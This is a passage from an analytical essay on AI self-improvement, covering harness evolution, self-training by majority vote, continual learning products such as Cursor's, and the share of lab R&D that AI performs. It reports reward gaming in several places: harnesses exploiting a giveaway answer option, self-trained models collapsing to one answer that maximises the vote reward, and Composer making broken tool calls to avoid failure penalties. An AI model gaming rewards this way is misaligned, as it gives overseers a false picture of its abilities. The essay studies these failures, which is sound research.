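*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test by comparing harness rewriting with repeated attempts that use the same amount of computing. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, three models averaged 68.2% with a simple harness. When each model made five attempts and chose the one it judged best, the average rose to 72.3%. Using the same amount of computing to rewrite the harness gave 67.4%, slightly below the simple harness. When the models could see the results of the benchmark's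 own tests, five attempts in the original harness solved 82.0% of the tasks, and five attempts in successively rewritten ones solved 79.0%. A harness evolved on 45 tasks left the average on 34 other tasks unchanged at 63.2%.

One of their explanations, which fits Ord's argument closely, is that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve at all, and that the remaining failures may come from the models themselves.

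The same researchers found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. With the same limit on actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only revise its play and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its harness. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. The models wrote themselves tools for comparing screens and marking routes, which raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game from 11.8 to 100. These games give constant feedback and leave much to learn, so the ceiling on these gains is evidently higher for some kinds of work than for others. But each harness was for a single game, and Wang and colleagues did not look for one that would help with other games.

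Using a newer model may still have raised scores more than changing the software did. Opus 4.8 scored 59.3 in these tests with VISTA, a harness with a memory that the model updates as it plays. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5.0, though possibly under different limits.

### Gains that do not carry over

An evolved harness can score higher because it has a better way of working, uses more computing per task, or relies on a trick that works only on that benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated these three causes in *Harness-Delta Attribution*. They gave the original harness as much computing as the evolved one used, and counted any improvement as the effect of computing. They also removed every benchmark-specific trick they could find from the evolved harness, and counted the drop in score as overfitting. The remaining gain was the most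 that a better way of working could explain.

Across 21 significant gains, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%, which leaves at most about a third for other causes. On a mathematics test called LiveMath, 21 of the 35 questions used in the search included an option stating that one of the other answers was correct but a stronger result could be proved. That option was always right, and all three methods learned to choose it. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, one harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and scored 100% without calling its model. It followed a complete set of rules for the game that Claude Opus 4.8 had written for the much smaller model.

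In three of the tests, Opus 4.8 edited its own harness, which makes these tests the closest to self-improvement. It gained 48.6 points on LiveMath, all of it from the trick. On a creativity test it gained 6.9 points, three quarters of which came from extra computing. On SWE-bench it gained nothing. Smaller models made gains on SWE-bench that remained after the analysis, but two of the five did worse than before on new tasks.

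Testing on new tasks does not always expose the problem. Some of LiveMath's test questions contained the same giveaway option, and one small model correctly answered all 53 of those but only 22 of the other 71.

Other studies found modest gains that carry over to other models or tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that a harness evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6% on tasks outside the search. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a harness tuned by Opus 4.6 raised the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.0% to 35.6%. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness evolved on three tasks in speeding up computer systems helped with similar tasks and with a different model, but showed no clear benefit on unrelated kinds of AI research. That last result matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a laboratory's work is far more varied than those three tasks.

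The evidence favours Ord's view for ordinary coding and command-line work, where good models in good harnesses have little left to gain. It does not establish where the ceiling is, because the longest run of the Darwin Gödel Machine or Hyperagents lasted only 200 rounds. Nobody has followed such a system for thousands of rounds on fresh tasks with computing power held equal.

### Harness changes and full retraining compared

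| | Changing the harness | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | About 4 hours per new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 56 days for Olmo 3, and often months at the frontier |
| Cost per step | About $275 per new agent | $2.75 million for Olmo 3, and far more at the frontier |
| Undoing a step | Restore the earlier code | Reload the old weights and write off the training cost |
| Size of gain | 30 points on SWE-bench from a crude start, often near zero from a good one | Can raise every ability at once, including those the harness depends on |
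| Main limit | The fixed model's ability and the quality of the tests | Compute, data and time |

The cost per step understates the cost of improving the harness, because half the child agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did not work and most of the others did not improve on the best agent so far. But even the whole run cost little compared with pretraining, so it makes sense for a laboratory to do this work between training runs.

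Harness edits are also easier to inspect than changes to a model's weights, because an engineer can read a changed line of code and remove it. This advantage may shrink over a long run, since hundreds of automatic edits can produce a program that no one fully understands.

A new model can make an old harness more valuable or nearly useless. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better than its predecessor in the original harness but outperformed it in the evolved one. On Polyglot, the stronger models already did well with the crude tools, and 80 rounds of improvements added about one point.

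## Self-improvement by continuing to train the same model

A laboratory can get past the limits of a fixed model by training it further instead of pretraining a new one. This takes hours to weeks and, unlike a harness change, can alter the model's own capabilities. How far such training can go without people depends on the source of the training data and feedback.

With self-generated data, the model writes training examples, a filter discards the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a program such as a proof checker determines which attempts are rewarded. In continual learning from use, the model learns from the work it does after release. Test-time training updates the weights on the problem the model is about to attempt and usually discards the change afterwards.

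### SEAL

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model learns to write its own training data. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which for this task is a list of statements that follow from the passage. A training program fine-tunes the model on that list, changing only a small set of added weights. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

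The outer loop uses those answers to teach the model to write better self-edits. In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the program tested each self-edit on a separate copy of the model. The model then trained to imitate the self-edit that produced the best copy. The table shows the share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered correctly after two rounds.

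| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The model's own statements, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage hardly helped. With single passages, rewriting the text added 6 points and learning how to rewrite it added another 7, which made the small model's training data slightly better than data from the much larger GPT-4.1. With 200 passages, learning how to rewrite added less than 3 points. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. The model gained knowledge rather than reasoning ability, because it could already understand these passages when they were in its prompt.

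The other test used ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Here, each self-edit specified which rotated or flipped copies of the examples to train on, the learning rate and how long to train. On eight new puzzles, 29 of 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the outer loop and 0% when the model saw the examples but did not train. A set-up designed by people scored 100%, but Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that a good set-up was known to solve. A model can evidently learn to configure its own training, at least on a narrow selection of tasks.

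SEAL had no mechanism to prevent catastrophic forgetting. As the model updated itself on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it did not collapse. The method is also slow, because testing each self-edit means fine-tuning and evaluating a whole model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 250 would take two to three hours on a single machine. Every passage also needed a ready-made set of questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these too, but it would then be writing the test for its own self-edits.

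### Majority voting and shared errors

The simplest way for a model to grade its own answers is to take a vote among them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a mathematics model answer each problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every attempt that gave it. Training then made each attempt more or less likely according to how far its reward was above or below the average for that problem.

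Suppose the right answer to a counting problem is 12. The model gives 12 in 18 of its 32 attempts, and the other 14 are scattered over many wrong answers. So 12 wins the vote, and the average reward is 18/32, or about 0.56. Training strengthens each right attempt by 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 and weakens each wrong one by 0.56. The model gets better at the problem without being told the answer.

Suppose the model tends to count one case twice. It gives 15 in 18 attempts and the correct answer, 12, in only 9. The vote selects 15, so by the same arithmetic, training makes the mistake more likely and the correct answer less likely. In the next round 15 might win by 24 votes to 4, and the filter would assign it higher confidence than before.

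More votes do not fix this. Kellogg argues in *Recursive Improvement*, a blog post about an earlier self-training experiment, that adding voters drives the chance of a mistake towards zero, but this holds only if the model already favours the right answer. The table gives the chance that a vote is correct when there are two candidate answers.

| Number of votes | Model gives the right answer 60% of the time | Model gives the right answer 40% of the time |
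|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 33 | 88% | 12% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Majority voting reinforces the answers the model already tends to give. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong far more often on harder problems, so voting is least reliable on the problems the model could learn the most from.

In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, training on answers chosen by vote at first worked about as well as training on true answers. On a set of 17,398 competition problems, this lasted until somewhere between 400 and 600 training steps, when accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This earns the maximum reward because every answer matches the vote. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes another experiment, in which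 the model came to favour the answer "1". The training reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer was 1.

Given all this, voting works surprisingly often. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a good explanation. Each training step adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of problems, and at practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from that problem itself. Wrong votes on unrelated problems push the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while right votes share a direction and add up. When the researchers reversed up to 30% of the true marks at random, the direction of the update stayed the same. But it was badly distorted when they reversed the same fraction systematically, targeting the longest correct answers and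 the shortest incorrect ones.

An error therefore does most damage when it recurs both across attempts at one problem, so that it wins the vote, and across many problems, so that it survives the averaging. A habit of double counting would recur in both ways. An error that affects only one problem may do little harm. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) even reports gains on other mathematics tests after training on 32 problems where almost every vote was wrong. It attributes this to the model overfitting to those few problems without changing its general behaviour. In the main comparison by Wilson and colleagues, training on true answers still ended ahead.

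A developer can avoid the collapse by stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop, but the training then depends on answers from outside the model.

### Tasks with checkable answers

A program that checks each answer avoids shared errors, because its result does not depend on the model's most common answer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on correct answers, it continued to improve past the point where training by majority vote had collapsed.

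This method needs a steady supply of tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Training compares attempts at the same task, so a task that the model always solves or always fails has no effect on the weights. Wilson and colleagues found that only 164 of the 256 mathematics problems in one batch had both right and wrong attempts. As a model improves, more of its old tasks become useless for training, and people or models have to produce harder ones. A model can do much of that work itself for programming and formal mathematics, but not for choosing a research direction.

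### Products that keep learning

Cursor updates some of its models while people use them. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

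0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above a quarter. In September 2025 Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss fewer bad ones. The model had mostly learned when to show nothing.

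Cursor can update the weights of Composer, its larger coding agent, every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the model before release. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

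Cursor at first excluded any attempt in which the model called a tool incorrectly, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a benchmark. This is plausible for code that a programmer reads within the hour, but less reassuring for work whose faults take months to appear.

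Frequent updates also invalidate earlier safety tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is this loss of certification, not the GPU time. Cursor can run automatic tests within five hours, but a thorough outside review of a frontier model would take longer.

### Learning on the job in 2026

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares ways for a model to learn from experience. The researchers gave a model with 9 billion weights a series of related tasks in each of four settings: fixing bugs in one software project, handling files through a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to one database. The model could learn by keeping records of past successes in its context (the text it reads before answering), by updating a small set of added weights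 through reinforcement learning, or by both. They scored it on each task before it could learn from that task.

| Method | Software project | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weight updates | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Past successes in context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

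Keeping records worked much better than changing the weights. Using both raised the average by only 2.2 points over records alone, which could be chance, since the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. A different weight-update method, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen feedback or a successful attempt, slightly lowered the average when used alone.

The two ways of learning affected behaviour differently. With records in its context, the model stopped looking up things it had seen before, but it also began to submit database queries without trying them first. Reinforcement learning restored much of this checking. The runs had only 21 to 44 tasks, which probably favours records, because training needs many examples and a context window eventually fills up. On the database, which had the most tasks, weight updates alone did about as well as records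 alone.

Records still leave a lot of room for improvement. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels with its weights frozen. An agent that fails one level cannot attempt the next, so the score also reflects how hard the individual levels are. Nobody has yet used the exam to test a model that updates its weights.

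*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model that improved at mathematics by editing its own weights directly. The open model, which has 27 billion weights, had access to those weights, its graded answers to practice problems, and a programming tool with all training functions switched off. It could run itself 20 times to test its ideas. It found directions in its internal activity that seemed linked to its failures, and reduced how much certain weights added to the activity in those directions. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

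This is closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI than anything that relies on a training run, but the loop was not recursive. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out that every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Five of the eight sessions it describes ended with the model withdrawing its edit. Much of the benefit also seems to have come from the model no longer getting stuck while answering. In one example, the original model repeated a sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. Models from the same family with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights either made no edit or damaged themselves, so larger models may do better, though Fan and colleagues did not test any.

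### Whether continual learning could replace full retraining

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a model called Agent-2 that never finishes training. Its developer updates the weights every day, training the model on data from the previous day's version and recordings of people at work, and constantly running reinforcement learning on new tasks. If this worked, the developer could add an improvement to the model the next day instead of waiting for a new base model. Even in the scenario, the company moves on within months to Agent-3, which depends on new training methods.

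The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also expects continual learning to matter more than anything else once AI reaches human level. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a future in which copies of a model do different jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model, which trains on all of it. He expects this to arrive gradually, with human-level learning perhaps another five to ten years away. He also expects diminishing returns from adding more copies, because after the first thousand working as consultants had learned a great deal, the millionth would learn very little that was new.

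Others expect it sooner. Transformer quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who now runs a company building continuously learning agents, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The public results of 2026 do not support Douglas's prediction. Google's Nested Learning design, in which some of a network's weights change quickly and others slowly, drew a lot of attention, but its test model had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such designs probably just make a model "forget a little bit less".

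Sceptics argue that experience on the job mainly teaches a model things specific to that job. An agent that works at one company for a year learns its codebase and its customers' habits, which is valuable, but it keeps the size, architecture and broad knowledge of its base model. Serving costs also limit each customer to small additions to a shared set of weights, and Transformer notes that such additions suit small updates better than large changes in skill. Nathan Lambert thinks developers hardly need continual learning, because larger systems with more context will come to behave as if they had it.

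Both sides have some evidence. If SemiAnalysis is right that post-training alone produced 18 months of gains in OpenAI's flagship models, continued training can greatly improve general ability, though OpenAI used planned training runs rather than learning from daily use. Cursor has trained on daily use and seen narrower gains. Its Tab model makes fewer unwanted suggestions, and measures of how users responded to Composer's work changed by 2% to 3%. Although Cursor had its five-hour loop running on Composer 1.5, it still built Composer 2 by further pretraining Kimi K2.5 on code.

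A direct test would start with two copies of one model, each with the same compute budget. The developer would update one copy continually for a year, on real work and checkable tasks, and use the other copy's budget to pretrain and post-train a replacement. The updated copy and the replacement would then attempt work that neither had trained on, including AI research. If continual learning can replace full retraining, the updated copy should keep up with the replacement on this unfamiliar work. If it mainly adds knowledge of particular jobs, the updated copy should do better on the jobs it has done and worse on everything else.

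An experiment that needs fewer resources would extend the one by Mirtaheri and colleagues, who tested each setting separately. Researchers could train the model in one setting after another and measure whether it learned the tenth setting faster than the first. Faster learning would suggest that experience had improved the model's general ability.

Developers would pretrain new base models less often if they came to rely on continual learning, so the time between base models is also some evidence of whether they have. DeepSeek's last two base models for its Flash line came out four and a half months apart.

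## How much of the work on the next model AI now does

A laboratory that pretrains a new base model can give much of the work to its existing models. At Anthropic, AI writes most of the code and, under supervision, leads about a quarter of the research and development. Staff still choose the research directions and decide which results justify a large training run. METR attributes most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI, but AI seems to have sped up the work around the training run far more than the run itself.

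### What AI does at each step

| Step | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Suggests next steps, and proposes experiments on a given problem | Choose the problems and abandon dead ends |
| Code | Writes most of it and checks changes for bugs | Set the goals and review the result |
| Experiments | Builds, runs and analyses them | Decide which are worth the compute |
| Data | Builds datasets and generates practice tasks | Decide what the model should learn |
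| Decision to scale up | Analyses the results behind it | Make the decision |
| Training run | Watches for faults and tracks down their causes | Plan the run and help launch it |
| Evaluation | Runs tests and grades answers | Choose the tests and judge what the results mean |

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

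AI agents' success varies widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, puts their unaided success at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them. Agents can sometimes do several days' work, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that without help they completed only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They also failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model.

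Even so, OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. OpenAI sorted the agents' activity into six phases of research and found growth across the phases since January, though agents rarely did high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had made more compute available over the same period, so the increase wasn't due to agents alone.

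Agents can already save a lot of time when a training job fails. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The work would normally have taken two to three days.

### Anthropic's figures and how it measured them

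In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company's attribution software misses some of Claude's lines, and the rest includes files that other programs generate, so people probably wrote well under 20%. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

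The fourfold gain in output that Anthropic staff estimated for Claude Mythos Preview was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. They compared their output with the model to their output without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, complains that Anthropic never made clear what the figure meant or how much the company believed it. A real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect much faster progress.

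The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which in September 2026 introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Anthropic built the index by examining Slack messages and other internal records, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, and graded the work on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with no human involved. At level 3, AI collaborates closely with a person. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

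Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The index measures how much of the work AI leads, not how much faster the work goes. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude cut that time to zero while the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long. Work would then go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

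Anthropic's most ambitious demonstration was an April 2026 project on weaker models supervising stronger ones, in which Claude agents scored 97% and two human researchers scored 23%. A score of 0% matches the weak model's own performance, and 100% matches the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 points on a test, a method that got the strong model to 70 would score 50%. Nine agents worked in parallel, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. They used about 800 hours in total and $18,000 of compute.

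The agents proposed and ran every experiment, so they did more than write code. But people had chosen a problem with a clear score, which lets agents try many ideas and keep whatever works.

### Why lines of code overstate progress

A program with twice as many lines is not twice as useful, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, and without Claude, no one at Anthropic would have made them.

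METR (2026) surveyed AI users and asked separately about value and speed, meaning how much less time a set of tasks takes. It separated them because speed overstates the benefit when people take on extra tasks because AI does them quickly, since those tasks may not be worth much.

Extra code also helps less when something else limits the research. In a METR (2026) note, Thomas Kwa works out what eight times as much code implies. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If coding took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work. But if every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, this would only double their output, including the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that researchers are using more of it per project than before.

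The size of the coding speedup then depends on how well extra code can replace other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The table shows calculations from a standard version of this model.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Resulting rise in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
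| 2 | 4.8-fold | 2.9-fold |

In all three cases, eight times as much code means less than three times as much research. Even that estimate assumes that researchers waste none of the code and divide their time as well as possible, and it ignores any time spent waiting for compute. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap between the increase in code and the increase in research.

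Human review has already become one such limit at Anthropic, because engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude now also checks every change. The company found that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, leaving the rest for people to find.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside group, has also tried to measure the speed of progress directly. It worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about 15 key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi, reproduces the list of what METR could see: benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, code counts and spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR runs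 on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

METR estimates that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

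The result depends a good deal on which models and tests go into it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The acceleration may be overstated, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

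METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that contribution. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Staff believe AI helps them far more than this. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls in October, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight, because staff had put little effort into answering and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Kwa's model shows one reason for the difference, and a shortage of compute for experiments would be another.

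Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a shortened version of a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

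That is a reasonable worry, but the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no strong evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Readers therefore have to take the most important finding about the future largely on trust. But some of the evidence that was cut may support a stronger case than the public one, which is how Zvi reads the report.

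METR also compared its findings with what Anthropic had told the public in August. It said the company's risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

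Independent evidence of this kind is scarce. In an October 2026 TIME article, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Billy Perrigo likewise describes a report on the companies' efforts to build self-improving AI as a rare look at that work.

### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports that AI generates half of Google's new code, but this figure has the same weaknesses as Anthropic's. The results from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, are better evidence because its developers measured its effect on training.

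Engineers give AlphaEvolve a working program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models with fixed weights propose changes to the program, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts as examples. In one project the program was a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit Google's chips. Training repeats these multiplications many times, and they run in a kernel, a small low-level program that carries out one kind of operation. Google DeepMind collected the sizes of real multiplications, used half for the search and kept the other half for testing.

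In its 2025 account of the system, Google DeepMind reported that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The second figure is much smaller because the kernel is only a small part of the run. At 1.23 times the speed, the kernel takes 19% less time. For that to shorten the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it, so even eliminating the kernel's running time would have shortened the run by only about 5%.

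A run of 100 days would therefore finish one day earlier. This is a feedback loop, since a Gemini model helped make later Gemini models faster to train. But AlphaEvolve may have saved more engineering time than computing time. Its search took days, while experts would have needed weeks to tune the kernel by hand.

Simpler tests show much larger speed-ups. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating these results as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, improved a rule that Google's engineers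 had already tuned.

AI can also give a laboratory more chips to train on. In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown says that moving Claude to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. He says Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days, with almost no human help, and wrote or adapted nearly all the kernels. Brown was promoting Anthropic's shares, and a model that runs on a new chip does not necessarily run efficiently. If his account is accurate, Mythos greatly reduced the engineering work in a job that could otherwise delay a training run.

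### Whether AI is still a tool in human hands

Some researchers see nothing fundamentally new in this. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. He thinks attempts to have models train and improve new ones have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Elon Musk has said of xAI's models that "every successive model is built by the one before it", but by Thickstun's account that could describe almost any model whose developers used a coding assistant.

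The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's evidence in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He thinks the increase in AI-written code suggests that the technology is helpful, but not that it has made "a great leap." Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech accuses the big companies of joining a "hype train." Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days before it published the code figures, so it had an interest in impressing investors.

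Several findings support the critics' description of how people and AI divide the work. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR's view, as McCandlish summarises it, is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Agents at OpenAI rarely do high-level planning. In Anthropic's test of research judgment, Mythos Preview usually improved on the researcher's choice in cases where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

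METR's estimate is the best reply to Giansiracusa's criticism, which was made five months before the estimate came out. If the estimate is roughly right, AI tools used by people have been enough to nearly double the pace of progress at one laboratory. The share of the work that Claude leads also rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a helper whose role has hardly changed. The critics are right that people still direct the work, but we can infer little from that about how fast it goes.

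### Shorter training runs or faster preparation

Only one of these results, AlphaEvolve's 1%, is a measured reduction in the length of a frontier training run. Agents that find the cause of a crash in two hours instead of two days also save time during a run, but nobody has published the total. Most of the other gains are in writing code, running small experiments, analysing results and preparing new chips, which all happen before the final run or alongside it.

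AI could shorten runs much more by finding better training methods. Brown gives the example of a method that needs a quarter of the compute. A laboratory could use it to train the same model in a quarter of the time, or to train a much better model with the usual amount of compute. A company competing to have the best model will usually choose the better model. This fits METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved faster without faster growth in training compute.

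AI has therefore made each training run produce more and take much less time to prepare, but it has not made the run much shorter. If preparation keeps getting faster and training does not, the run will take up a growing share of the time between one model and the next.

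## Whether retraining time limits an intelligence explosion

AI has sped up research much more than it has shortened training runs, so training could become the step that holds the loop back. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every large gain in capability needs a full retraining.
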